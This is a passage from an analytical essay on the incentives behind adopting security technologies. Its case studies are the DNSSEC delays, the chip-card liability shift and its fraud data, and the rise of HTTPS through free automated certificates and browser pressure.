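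Finally, the formula does not account for parties that may work to stop others from adopting. Ozment and Schechter report an argument by Fetzer and Jim that VeriSign, the company that ran .com, had a reason to delay DNSSEC. VeriSign also sold certificates, and signed domain names could do part of the same job. Its domain and certificate businesses each brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Ozment and Schechter reply that cheap competitors had already taken the part of the certificate market most at risk. Neither side showed that VeriSign had obstructed anything. But a necessary party that would lose from success can do more damage than many indifferent ones. Thaler likewise observes that transitions become much harder when an opponent can put significant resources into resisting them.

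### What engineers learned from other protocols

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on internet standards, has published two guides on adoption. The earlier one, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), compared protocols that had spread with others that had not. It found that early success depended most on meeting a real need and on benefiting early adopters even though the rest of the internet had not changed, and much less on technical quality.

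Two of their cases show the contrast. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, was insecure because it used its cipher badly. It spread anyway, because the owner of a wireless network could turn it on without anyone else's cooperation and had no alternative. Multicast was designed to let a sender transmit one copy of a video, which routers would duplicate for many viewers. It was efficient, but every router along the way had to support it. It mainly benefited the applications that sent the video, while network operators had to do much of the work. Some operators charged by the amount of data sent, so multicast also threatened their income.

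Thaler and Aboba conclude that adoption is easiest when the people who must install and run a technology also gain the most from it. In their view, calling the problem chicken-and-egg describes the symptoms without explaining why some party in the chain has no reason to act. They also include burdens that designers tend to forget, such as retraining staff and interference with existing tools. Bucknall and colleagues add that people who are used to the price of an insecure product may refuse to pay extra for security, even if they would have paid the full price at the outset.

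The later guide, by Thaler, covers replacing one system with another. Benefits should exceed costs for every party that has to act, since a party that loses won't be persuaded by a large total gain. If the old and new systems cannot work together, everyone must either switch on the same day, which is impractical for large numbers, or run both. Running both costs more, lets attackers choose the weaker system, and allows the old one to keep spreading. Thaler therefore recommends that a transition plan set out each party's incentives, the conditions for moving to the next phase, a measure of success and a fallback.

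He also warns that wishful thinking can distort an analysis of incentives. Ozment and Schechter provide an example. They expected a partial mandate, useful companion products and subsidised software to be enough to get those who would benefit from DNSSEC to adopt it widely, though they were unsure how quickly. Twenty years later, DNSSEC protects roughly 3% of lookups. They had correctly identified the parties and the available measures, but the chart behind their forecast showed the effect the measures were meant to have. It drew total benefit above cost, and they had measured neither. The same mistake is easy to make with the four-number formula, especially with *s*, which a system's advocates tend to overestimate.

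Guérin and colleagues classified about 250 internet standards as successes or failures and looked for features that predicted which they would be. Protocols were more likely to succeed if they made other protocols more useful, and less likely if they faced an established rival or did not work with an earlier version. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017), the published study, adds that protocols requiring adoption across the whole internet are also less likely to succeed. About 60% of a random sample of 200 standards had succeeded, which contradicts Levä and Suomi's remark that most protocols fall short because too few people adopt them.

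Guérin's model gave IPv6 a 1.5% chance of success. It gave a 75% chance to a hypothetical version that worked with IPv4, could spread gradually and required no changes to other protocols. The 1.5% now looks much too low, since between 42% and 50% of internet users have IPv6. The model covered features of the design, but Guérin attributes the later growth largely to outside changes, as IPv4 addresses ran out and began to cost money, and IPv6 equipment caught up in quality. Estimates of critical mass therefore need repeating every few years.

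### Questions to ask before choosing a lever

| Question | Sign of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Who has to act, and for how many users does each of them decide? | Campaigns aimed at users change nothing, and coverage jumps when a supplier changes a default |
| Does each of those parties gain more than it pays? | One group adopts and another that is equally necessary does not |
| What does the first adopter gain if nobody follows? | Equipment supports the system, but owners leave it switched off |
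| Would the last party gain by joining if all the others had? | Coverage falls whenever funding or enforcement stops |
| Do the first adopters make joining more attractive to the next group? | Nearly everyone under the mandate complies, and hardly anyone else joins |
| Is there a cheaper way to solve the same problem? | The problem gets worse, and parties spend their money on workarounds |
| How often will the system block something legitimate? | Operators set it to warn without blocking, or turn it off after the first failure |
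| Who loses if it succeeds? | A necessary party supports the goal in public and keeps finding reasons to wait |

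## Making someone liable for the loss: chip cards

Before October 2015, an American shop that bought a chip terminal mainly saved money for its customers' banks. That month, the card networks began making shops without a terminal pay for certain counterfeits, rather than ordering them to buy one. The number of American shop locations that accepted chips rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019). The rule did much more to spread terminals than to reduce fraud as a whole, because thieves moved to transactions that the chip didn't protect.

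### Why a copied stripe works and a copied chip payment does not

A copied magnetic stripe works because its data never change. A chip uses a secret key to make a new code for each payment, so a copied code fails. *Chip and Spin*, Anderson, Bond and Murdoch's 2005 critique of the new British cards, describes a cheap version of the chip and a more expensive one. With the cheap version, only the issuer can check the code, because giving every terminal a copy of the key would be too dangerous. A terminal with no connection to the bank therefore has to accept the payment before the code can be checked. The card also checks the customer's PIN itself, so a forger can program a counterfeit chip to accept any PIN. This made the cheap cards even less secure than stripe cards at unconnected terminals. The more expensive version uses its own private key to sign fresh data from the terminal, which can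 verify the signature immediately. The British cards that Anderson and colleagues examined appeared to be the cheap version.

Fallback was a bigger weakness. When a terminal cannot read a chip, it reads the stripe instead, so a thief can put copied stripe data on a card with a broken chip. Banks were reluctant to turn fallback off. Anderson and colleagues note that static electricity ruins the chips of several per cent of cardholders each year, and that travellers still needed the stripe in countries without chip terminals.

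### Who paid for a counterfeit before and after

Suppose a thief copies a card and uses the copy to buy a $500 television. The cardholder complains, and the bank that issued the card refunds the $500. Before the liability shift, that bank usually absorbed the loss. Now, if the genuine card has a chip and the shop's terminal could read only the stripe, the bank can charge the $500 back to the shop's own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer can then take the money from the shop, which has also lost the television.

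In every other case the issuing bank still pays. The U.S. Payments Forum's *EMV Fraud Liability Shift* (2017) counts a terminal as chip-enabled only if it is certified and able to process chip payments, so a shop that had bought readers but was waiting for certification was still liable.

Suppose a shop takes $2 million a year in card payments made in person. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, calculates that counterfeits cost $9 per $10,000 spent in 2015 on debit cards using networks such as Visa and Mastercard. At that rate, the shop would see $1,800 of counterfeit purchases a year. If new terminals cost $3,000 and last five years, upgrading costs $600 a year. Before the liability shift, the shop would have spent that $600 to save the banks up to $1,800. After the shift, a shop without new terminals pays for every counterfeit of a chip card.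 Once a third of its customers' cards have chips, it can expect to pay $600 a year for counterfeits, so upgrading breaks even. When all of them have chips, upgrading saves it $1,200 a year.

The liability shift changes the bank's incentive even more. Suppose counterfeits cost the bank $2 per card each year and a chip costs $1 per card each year. Before the shift, a chip saved money only at shops that could read it, so the bank broke even only once about half of shops had chip terminals. After the shift, a chip removes nearly the whole $2 immediately, because shops with chip terminals stop the counterfeits and shops without them pay for the fraud. The bank therefore gains about $1 per card each year even if no shop has installed a chip terminal.

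A liability shift can end a coordination failure because banks profit from going first, and each chip card they issue raises the fraud losses that shops without chip readers can expect to pay. American banks moved first, which is why chip cards were so much more common than chip transactions at the end of 2016.

As some shops upgrade, counterfeiters move to the others, which gives those shops more reason to upgrade too. If half of all shops upgrade and the same counterfeiters move to the other half, each remaining shop's exposure doubles. The shop in the example then breaks even when only a sixth of cards have chips. But a café that takes $100,000 a year faces an average loss of only $90, and probably less, since counterfeiters prefer goods they can resell. If a terminal would cost the café $150 a year, upgrading would cost more than it saves. Liability alone can therefore leave many small,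 low-risk shops that never upgrade.

### France, the United Kingdom and the United States

France switched to chip cards without such a rule. Its two competing card schemes merged in the 1980s to offer a single card that every shop could take, and Stervinou (2015), of the French central bank, says there was a clear need for public intervention. Banks introduced chip cards across the country in 1988, according to BNP Paribas' *Smart cards, a French invention that revolutionised payments*. With one national scheme, a bank did not have to guess whether the others would follow.

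French card fraud fell by 45% and counterfeiting by 78% in a single year in the early 1990s, according to American Banker's *French card group sees fraud drop 45%*. But Anderson and colleagues write that fraud later rose again as criminals took stolen French cards to Germany and Britain, where terminals read the magnetic stripe.

Britain's liability shift took effect on 1 January 2005. That week, a survey of almost 500 outlets found that fewer than half were ready for chip and PIN, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Most UK retailers missed Chip & PIN deadline*. From 14 February 2006, customers had to use a PIN in shops with the equipment. By January 2007, about 900,000 tills (98% of the total) and 97% of cards could use chip and PIN, according to Security World Market (2007). The programme cost £1 billion to £2 billion, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on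 the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. That equalled 8 to 15 years of counterfeit losses at the 2004 rate, so the case for the programme also depended on PINs stopping the use of lost and stolen cards.

The United States started a decade later, partly because chips offered less benefit there. Anderson and colleagues report that Spanish banks, which did not use chips, had cut fraud by more than French banks by making terminals check every payment with the bank. American terminals already did this for most payments. According to an Atlanta Fed paper, many in the industry argued that the savings from chips did not yet justify the cost, although the paper's own data suggested that a business case for chips was emerging. *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* (2010) attributes the slow progress to conflicts of interest, inadequate incentives and a lack of coordination.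 Fraud also cost only $3 billion to $4 billion a year, while shops paid banks about $30 billion a year in fees on card payments.

Waiting became more expensive as other countries switched to chip cards. Criminals copied British cards and used the copies where terminals still read magnetic stripes, and the British payments association pressed the United States to switch. By 2012 the American rate of in-person fraud was more than three times that of Australia, France or the United Kingdom, according to the Atlanta Fed's *We're Number 1, but Why* (2020).

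When Visa (2011) announced its plan, the United States was the only country that had not committed to a liability shift. Visa gave shops four years' notice and required the companies that process payments to be ready for chips by April 2013. As a reward, shops that took at least 75% of their Visa transactions on chip-enabled terminals could skip an annual check of their data security. Visa also wanted the new terminals to accept payments from mobile phones, so reducing fraud was not its only motive.

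Most businesses still missed the date, according to eWeek's *EMV Liability Shift Still Leaves Missing Pieces*. Visa (2016) reported that 1.46 million were ready a year later. By June 2019, about 80% of storefronts accepted chips. Britain had taken about two years to equip 98% of its tills for chip cards.

Fuel pumps took longer still. Visa first set the deadline for pumps at October 2017, then postponed it to October 2020 because suitable equipment was not ready. In the meantime, it let banks recover counterfeit losses from fuel stations where fraud exceeded set thresholds. This was a sensible compromise because it put pressure on the stations with the most fraud without penalising every station for lacking equipment it could not yet buy.

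### Where the fraud went

British figures cover the longest period. The 2004 and 2008 figures come from Electronic Payments International, the 2012 figures from Light Blue Touchpaper, and the later ones from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

| Year | Losses from counterfeit cards | Losses from remote purchases (online, phone and mail) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
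| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2012 | £42.1m | £245.8m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Counterfeit losses were 31% higher in 2008 than in 2004, even though nearly every British till had a chip reader by then. The chips worked in British shops, where losses on in-person payments fell from £218.8m in 2004 to £73m in 2007, according to *Card fraud up by a quarter*. But fraud abroad rose by 77% in 2007 and reached 39% of all British card losses. Shops had also begun asking for PINs, so a criminal who tampered with a terminal could record both the stripe data and the PIN, then use a copy of the card in a foreign cash machine. Counterfeiting fell sharply only when other countries installed chip terminals too.

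Losses from remote purchases more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, but the boom in online shopping could explain much of the rise, even if chip cards pushed no counterfeiters into remote fraud. Anderson and colleagues report that these losses had already risen by 24% in 2004, before the liability shift, and that remote purchases had grown fivefold since 1999. Four more years of growth at 24% would have taken losses to about £357m, more than the actual figure for 2008. This projection is weak evidence, because it relies on a single year's growth and banks were already issuing chip cards in that year.

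In the United States, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, according to *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). Remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud shrank. Yet Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no immediate surge in remote fraud after the switch to chip cards, unlike in many other countries. The two findings are compatible because Gerdes and colleagues counted dollars of fraud on all cards, whereas Hayashi measured debit card fraud as a share of spending, and spending was growing too.

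It is less clear how far counterfeiting fell in the United States. Visa reports that by March 2019 the value of counterfeit fraud had dropped by 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and by 62% at all shops. The 62% is the better measure, because the 87% leaves out fraud by thieves who went to another shop. Hayashi's figures for debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard are much less encouraging. Counterfeits cost $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015, $6.60 in 2017 and $9.10 in 2021. The most recent figure, which Hayashi published through the Kansas City Fed in 2026, is $8.00 for 2023. In Australia and France the rate was about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021.

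The sources disagree partly because they cover different data. Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in 2019, while Hayashi uses debit data from large banks and had to estimate how much of their customers' spending was in person. Hayashi suspects that criminals were copying more magnetic stripes, then using cards with deliberately damaged chips so that terminals would fall back to the stripe. The bank generally bears the loss when a fallback payment is fraudulent, so a shop that has upgraded has little reason to refuse one.

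That trick will work for as long as cards have stripes. Under a timetable that Mastercard announced in 2021, American banks can leave the stripe off new cards from 2027, and the last Mastercard credit and debit cards with stripes will disappear by 2033, 18 years after the American liability shift and 45 years after France introduced chip cards nationally. British banks still recorded 18,477 cases of counterfeit fraud in 2025, typically involving copied cards used in countries without chip and PIN.

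All these figures are observational, but they are good evidence that chips stop counterfeiting where both the card and the terminal use them. British losses fell in upgraded shops, rose in places that still read stripes, and fell there too once those places upgraded, as we would expect if chips work. The evidence that liability made shops upgrade is weaker because it rests mostly on timing. Visa changed several rules at once, and some shops wanted to take payments by phone anyway. Fuel stations had a later liability date, but they are a poor comparison group because the shortage of equipment would have delayed them regardless. Still, the worked example shows that the incentive could have been large enough, and the speed of the change after 2015 makes it likely that liability mattered.

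### Who ended up paying

American retailers complain that the banks saved money at their expense. Merchants paid 38.3% of debit card fraud losses in 2011 and banks paid 59.8%, according to PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*. By 2023 merchants paid 49.9% and banks 28.3%, according to the Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, which adds that merchants also prepay for fraud through the fees on each transaction. These totals include online fraud, which merchants largely paid for already, so some of the change would have happened without the liability shift.

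Hayashi's in-person figures isolate the effect better. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, banks' losses fell between 2015 and 2017 while merchants' losses rose. By 2021 merchants were losing $7.90 per $10,000 and banks $4.30. On the debit networks that grew out of cash machines, where customers usually enter a PIN, banks still lost more than merchants.

The bankers replied that retailers' own data breaches had exposed millions of customers, so retailers should invest in security too. Cooper and Zywicki, two law professors, argue that adopting chips was an efficient response to more capable criminals. They may be right, but the retailers' complaint is about who received the gain. In the worked example, spending $600 to prevent $1,800 of fraud is efficient, yet the shop pays the $600 and the bank keeps the $1,800. The networks could have shared the gain by lowering fees for shops that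 upgraded.

Anderson and colleagues worried more about customers. Under British law a forged signature was void, so in practice the banking industry paid when a thief signed for goods. A PIN payment leaves no signature that could be shown to be forged. If someone enters the right number, the bank can say the customer must have been careless, and the customer can hardly prove otherwise. Anderson and colleagues predicted that shops would bear the losses from disputed signature payments, and that customers would increasingly bear those from disputed PIN payments. They also expected security to suffer, since banks that can pass on their losses have less reason to prevent them.

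Some customers did report this treatment. Light Blue Touchpaper describes a woman whose bank refused to refund payments on a card she had neither requested nor received. Nobody knows how common such cases were, because the industry's statistics left out losses that banks refused to refund. The same omission may exaggerate the fall in online fraud after 2008, when banks introduced an extra password for online purchases and terms that made customers responsible for its use. UK Finance now says that banks refund almost all cases of card fraud.

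American customers have stronger legal protection. Federal rules generally limit a debit card customer's loss to $50 if they report a missing card within two business days, and to $500 after that, though the limit can disappear if they ignore a statement for 60 days. Even so, cardholders' share of debit fraud losses rose from under 2% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023. Hayashi has not found the cause but suggests that customers may have become more careless or banks stricter about refunds. PINs are unlikely to explain the rise, because cardholders lost much less per dollar spent in person on the networks that usually require a PIN.

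The third dispute is over the American decision not to require PINs on most cards. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief from using the genuine card, so most countries added a PIN. American credit cards, and debit cards on networks such as Visa, used signatures until the networks dropped that requirement in 2018. Losses from lost and stolen debit cards on those networks rose from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.80 in 2023, compared with $2.20 on the networks that usually require a PIN.

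Cooper and Zywicki reply that a PIN mandate would probably cost society more than it saved, and that policy should not aim for zero fraud. A rough test is to compare fraud on the two kinds of network, which differs by $2.60 per $10,000, or 1.3 cents per purchase if the average purchase is $50. At that rate, a PIN is worthwhile only if the extra seconds at the till, the forgotten numbers and the equipment together cost less than 1.3 cents per purchase. The costs and benefits are closer than critics of the American system tend to admit. The gap may understate how much fraud PINs prevent, though, because some PIN networks now waive them for small purchases. Britain has made a similar compromise with contactless cards, which normally need no PIN for small payments and accounted for £46.8m of fraud in 2025.

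### When liability works

A liability rule suited counterfeit card fraud unusually well because customers could see unfamiliar charges on their statements and had every reason to report them. Where losses stay hidden, as with the refunds that British banks refused, a rule can appear to reduce harm even if the harm has continued and is just not counted.

Someone must also be able to determine cheaply who is liable for each loss. The payment record shows whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it, so a card network can assign the loss without a court case. It can then collect the money through the shop's bank, which handles the shop's card payments. But the record shows only where the thief used the copied card, which may not be where the data was stolen. A shop whose poor security exposes thousands of cards pays nothing under this rule if the thieves use the copies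 elsewhere.

The party that pays for a loss must be able to prevent it. A shop can buy a chip terminal, but fuel stations could not upgrade until the equipment was ready, and customers cannot check a terminal for tampering. Anderson and colleagues would place liability on whoever can manage the risk. That party can change during a rollout. Once a shop has upgraded, the bank is better placed to stop counterfeits, because it can decline suspicious payments that fall back to the magnetic stripe and issue cards without one.

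Finally, liability works only if losses are frequent, and small enough for the liable party to pay. The shop in the example could expect to lose about $1,800 every year and could compare that with the price of a terminal. Suppose it instead faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1.8 million loss. The average loss is the same, but a shop with only $100,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 a year, and it would not spend $600 to avoid it. Liability for diverted AI chips could have the same problem if the harm is rare and very large.

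## Making the new way free and the old way costly: HTTPS

HTTPS spread because a nonprofit cut the cost of adopting it to almost nothing, while browser makers made it steadily less comfortable to go without. According to Thompson and colleagues, HTTPS carried about 30% to 45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020. A liability rule like the one for chip cards would have done little for the web, because people seldom find out that someone has read their traffic on a café's network, and they could rarely prove that a particular site's lack of encryption had cost them money.

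### Two decades of partial use

By 2015 HTTPS had been available to site owners for twenty years, but most still did not use it. Aas and colleagues report that in mid-2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name. GoDaddy charged $69 and Symantec $399. Paying more brought little benefit, because browsers treat all certificates of this basic kind alike. Authorities added warranties and security scans, which made their offers hard to compare, and Symantec charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate with a more modern type of key.

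The work of installing a certificate also put people off. It often took administrators more than an hour, and many got it wrong. A 2013 study found that only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers were set up correctly, and about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners also let about 20% of certificates lapse at renewal, and a lapsed certificate triggers a browser warning. A site with no encryption triggered no warning, so an owner who let a certificate lapse was worse off than one who had never adopted HTTPS.

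For someone who writes a blog about birds and values their time at $40 an hour, HTTPS would cost about $220 a year, and the benefit would go to readers who had not asked for it. For a site like this, *b* in the four-number formula was close to zero, so there was no critical mass that a temporary push could reach. Somebody had to lower the cost of HTTPS permanently or penalize sites that went without it.

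StartCom, a certificate authority, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but owners still had to install them by hand. It also charged for cancelling a certificate, which became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed software flaw exposed the private keys of many servers and their owners needed replacements. Four years after the offer began, most page loads were still unencrypted. This suggests that price was not the only obstacle, though the offer's many conditions make it a poor test.

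### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

In 2012 researchers at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were designing a way to issue certificates automatically. A team at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was separately planning a free certificate authority. The two groups combined their projects in May 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the certificate authority, Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

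Its protocol, ACME, replaces the owner's hour of work with an exchange between a program on the web server and another at the authority. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) describes the steps. If a bakery wants a certificate for bakery.example, the program on its server creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt, much like opening an account. It then requests instructions for proving that it controls bakery.example.

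Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge. Usually the program has to put a file containing a given value at a set address on the site, or add an entry to the domain's DNS records. The program must also sign a random number with its private key, which ties the answer to the account. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file or looks up the entry. If it is correct, Let's Encrypt accepts signed requests from that account for bakery.example certificates. The program requests a certificate, installs it, and requests a replacement before it expires. In the summer of 2019, according to Aas and colleagues, 86% of successful challenges used a file on the site and 13% used DNS.

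Nobody at Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate by hand, which rules out some of the human errors that had led other authorities to issue certificates to the wrong people. Certbot, the most popular program for getting certificates on individual servers, also edits the server's settings, tests them and undoes the change if the test fails.

The challenge proves that someone controls a domain, but not that they are honest. Other authorities sell certificates that require staff to check a company's registration documents. Let's Encrypt does not offer these, because a program cannot do the checking and researchers found that visitors did not notice the difference. A more serious weakness is that the challenge travels over an unprotected network, so an attacker who can divert traffic near the server could pass it and obtain a false certificate. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checks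 from several parts of the internet at once, so that an attacker would have to divert most of them.

Let's Encrypt made its certificates last 90 days, when other authorities were selling ones that lasted a year or more. The short lifetime is meant to make renewing by hand inconvenient, so that most owners set up software to do it. Few people will renew by hand every quarter, but an owner with unusual equipment can still do so. The short lifetime also limits the damage from a stolen key, since some browsers do not check whether an authority has cancelled a certificate.

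Only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired. That count excludes sites that never renewed, so the contrast with the earlier 20% is less impressive than it looks. Manousis and colleagues found that 15% of domains had not renewed in the first months. Still, in 2019, 2.2% of the popular sites that relied on Let's Encrypt were using an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

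ISRG's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) lists an annual budget of $3.6 million and 187 million websites served, or about 2 cents per site. The money came from corporate sponsors, grants, donated services and gifts. The bill was small enough for a few dozen companies to pay, so nobody had to collect money from the millions who benefited. Some of these companies had commercial reasons to pay. Cisco, a founding sponsor that makes network equipment, used the certificates in several of its products.

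Only automation could have kept the bill that low. ISRG had 13 full-time staff in May 2019 and issued more than a million certificates on its busiest days. If a person had spent five minutes checking each one, those days would have required more than 10,000 people. Meanwhile, the average price at the five large authorities rose from $178 to $185 between 2015 and 2019, presumably because their remaining customers were not very sensitive to price.

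### One decision for millions of sites

Most owners of small sites rent space on a server run by a hosting company. Before Let's Encrypt, many of these companies either offered no HTTPS or told customers to buy a certificate and upload it themselves. A host that charged $60 a year couldn't include a $69 certificate in the price. Once certificates were free and required no staff time, hosts could turn on HTTPS for every customer at once.

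A few hosts did so almost immediately. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2017) traced the 4.3 million domains that had Let's Encrypt certificates after its first year. Three companies accounted for 47%: Automattic, which runs WordPress.com (22%), the French host OVH (19%) and the online shop platform Shopify (6%). About 98% of the domains were outside the million most popular. More than 90% of those at hosting companies were on shared hosting, the cheapest kind, where thin profit margins had made encryption least likely.

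By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Records of certificate requests show how few people had to decide anything. Over two months, Squarespace, which hosts sites that people build by dragging and dropping, obtained 5.1 million certificates from fewer than 50 internet addresses. Certbot accounted for half of the addresses that requested certificates but only 16% of the certificates.

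A certificate protects nobody until a server uses it. Manousis and colleagues reported that in early 2016 only 54% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates were using them, and suspected that some people had requested certificates out of curiosity. Aertsen and colleagues put the share with correct installations at 63% or more. Counts of certificates issued in those years therefore overstate how many sites had become safer.

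### Raising the cost of staying unencrypted

While the cost of HTTPS fell, Google and the browser makers attached a growing list of disadvantages to doing without it.

| Date | Change | Effect on an unencrypted site |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine begins to favour HTTPS sites | A slightly lower position, at first in fewer than 1% of searches |
| 2015–2016 | Browsers limit some features to HTTPS | No access to HTTP/2, a faster protocol, or in Chrome to the visitor's camera or location |
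| January 2017 | Chrome labels unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | A visible mark beside the address |
| July 2018 | Chrome extends the label to every unencrypted page | The same mark on all its pages |
| April 2026 | Chrome asks permission before connecting, for over a billion users who chose stronger protection | Some visitors turn back |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users by default | More visitors turn back |

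The penalties started small because warnings can hurt the browser maker as well as the site. People who see too many of them stop reading them or switch to another browser. In 2015 someone who opened 100 pages a day would have met 55 to 70 unencrypted ones, and a full-page warning before each would have made Chrome unusable. DeBlasio and colleagues write that while so much of the web was unencrypted, a label was the strongest warning that did not spoil browsing. Each site that adopted HTTPS made it a little easier for Google to penalise the rest. A gatekeeper in this position has the least power at the start, when coverage is low and that power would be most useful.

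The labels did not get every site to switch to HTTPS. Coverage barely changed for about five years, although certificates were free. Private sites were part of the remainder, but Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that switching was often not especially hard, but nobody there had paid attention to it. Many used HTTP only for an old address that redirected to an encrypted page, so visitors never saw the label.

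Google had offered the permission request as an optional setting since 2022. In 2025 it turned the setting on for a small percentage of Chrome users to find out how often it would interrupt them. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

These numbers are lower than the page-load figures suggest. If 2% of pages are unencrypted, someone who opens 100 pages a day will open 14 unencrypted ones a week. But people mostly return to the same sites. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for a site the user has approved and visited within the past two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Google announced on 21 October 2026 that Chrome had the setting on by default for everyone, which no other browser had done. By then, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than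 1% saw three or more.

Google could therefore impose the warning without driving many users away. It has not published how many people click through the warning, and it is too early to tell how many of the remaining sites will switch to HTTPS.

### What caused the rise

Free certificates, browser pressure, hosting companies' decisions and new fears of surveillance all arrived within a few years of each other. No browser maker set aside a random group of sites as a control, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed to HTTPS adoption, but the measurements do rule out some simple explanations.

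Let's Encrypt accounts for a great deal of the spread of HTTPS across sites, but much less of its growth in page loads. By January 2019 it had issued 57% of all certificates then valid. J.C. Jones, a Mozilla engineer who had designed much of its infrastructure, found that 90.4% of its early domains had never had a publicly trusted certificate before. Aas and colleagues found that only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox used a Let's Encrypt certificate in September 2019. Over the previous four years, the share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS had risen from 39% to just over 80%, according to ISRG. If connections are a fair guide to page loads, Let's Encrypt was directly protecting about 3% of all page loads (0.037 × 80%), or 3 points of the 41-point rise.

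That is a rough guide, since one page may open connections to a dozen servers and people who test browsers are not typical users. But even three times that figure would leave most of the rise unexplained. Most page loads go to big sites, which could easily afford a $178 certificate and mostly bought theirs from other authorities. Even among the long-established popular sites that were using Let's Encrypt by 2019, 75% had previously used HTTPS with a certificate from another authority.

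For small sites, it makes little sense to separate the effect of free certificates from that of hosting companies' decisions. The hosts had controlled those sites' servers for years but had not acted while certificates cost money, and many of their customers could not have installed even a free certificate themselves. Free certificates and the hosts' decisions together brought encryption to millions of sites that would probably have gone without it for much longer.

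Why the big sites switched is harder to establish. Browser pressure is the obvious candidate, because a label or a lost feature matters most to a company that depends on its visitors. But the label on every unencrypted page cannot have been the main cause. Aertsen and colleagues reported in mid-2017, a year before that label appeared, that more than half of page loads in both Chrome and Firefox already used encryption. The earlier search ranking and feature limits may have mattered, and so may the knowledge that more was coming. Encryption also no longer slowed servers noticeably, and some internet providers had begun inserting adverts into unencrypted pages, which gave publishers a commercial reason to object.

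In June 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Aertsen and colleagues write that the disclosures led to an "encryption rush", but they do not test this. The timing only partly supports their claim. After the disclosures, Google began encrypting the links between its data centres, and the body that sets internet standards declared mass monitoring to be an attack. Yet most Chrome page loads were still unencrypted two years later, and the founders of Let's Encrypt had joined forces the month before the first disclosures. Snowden seems likely to have influenced engineers at large companies, who then influenced everyone else through browsers and standards, but there is no sign that many bloggers bought certificates because of him.

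I think small sites probably needed free, automatically issued certificates to adopt HTTPS, and that pressure and self-interest did more to move web traffic to it. The evidence isn't strong enough to put percentages on these effects.

Making HTTPS free and penalising HTTP also depended on each other, because a browser maker could hardly have penalised a hobbyist for not paying $178 a year for a certificate.

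### Telling owners without penalising them

Telling site owners that something is wrong is one way of improving HTTPS that has been tested in a proper experiment. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues from Google and two universities looked for sites that had HTTPS but had set it up badly. Some used outdated encryption, some left out part of the chain of certificates that a browser needs, and some had a certificate about to expire. The researchers chose faults that browsers were not yet targeting with warnings, then randomly assigned sites to receive a message or nothing. In the main round, in March 2018, they sent 21,000 messages, kept about 8,000 sites as controls and tracked all the sites for 56 days.

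For most of the faults, owners who got a message were 25% to 56% more likely to fix the problem. But few owners fix anything in a typical two months, so the messages led only about 10% of sites to make a repair they would not have made anyway. For certificates about to expire, the messages had no detectable effect. It also made no difference whether the text stressed the danger to visitors or the technical details, or whether Google translated it into the owner's language. Several people who got an email from the university suspected a scam.

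Hosting companies again made a large difference. Cloudflare fixed all 30 incomplete chains on its sites in the sample, and Unified Layer, which runs several hosting brands, fixed 47 of 59. Most of those at Amazon and GoDaddy stayed broken. These counts include both sites that got messages and sites that did not, so they don't measure the effect of the messages, but they suggest that a campaign should start with the hosts.

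The experiment concerned repairs, and owners might respond differently if asked to adopt HTTPS. But these owners had already shown some interest in encryption, the repairs were mostly free, and the messages explained what to do. If the messages still made no difference for about nine in ten of them, information alone is a weak way to get owners to act.

### Replacing a key in 102 days

A gatekeeper can move much faster once the system is in place and renews itself. On 3 December 2026, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, P-256, from 15 March 2027, giving authorities and site owners 102 days to prepare. From that date, anyone who visits a site that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

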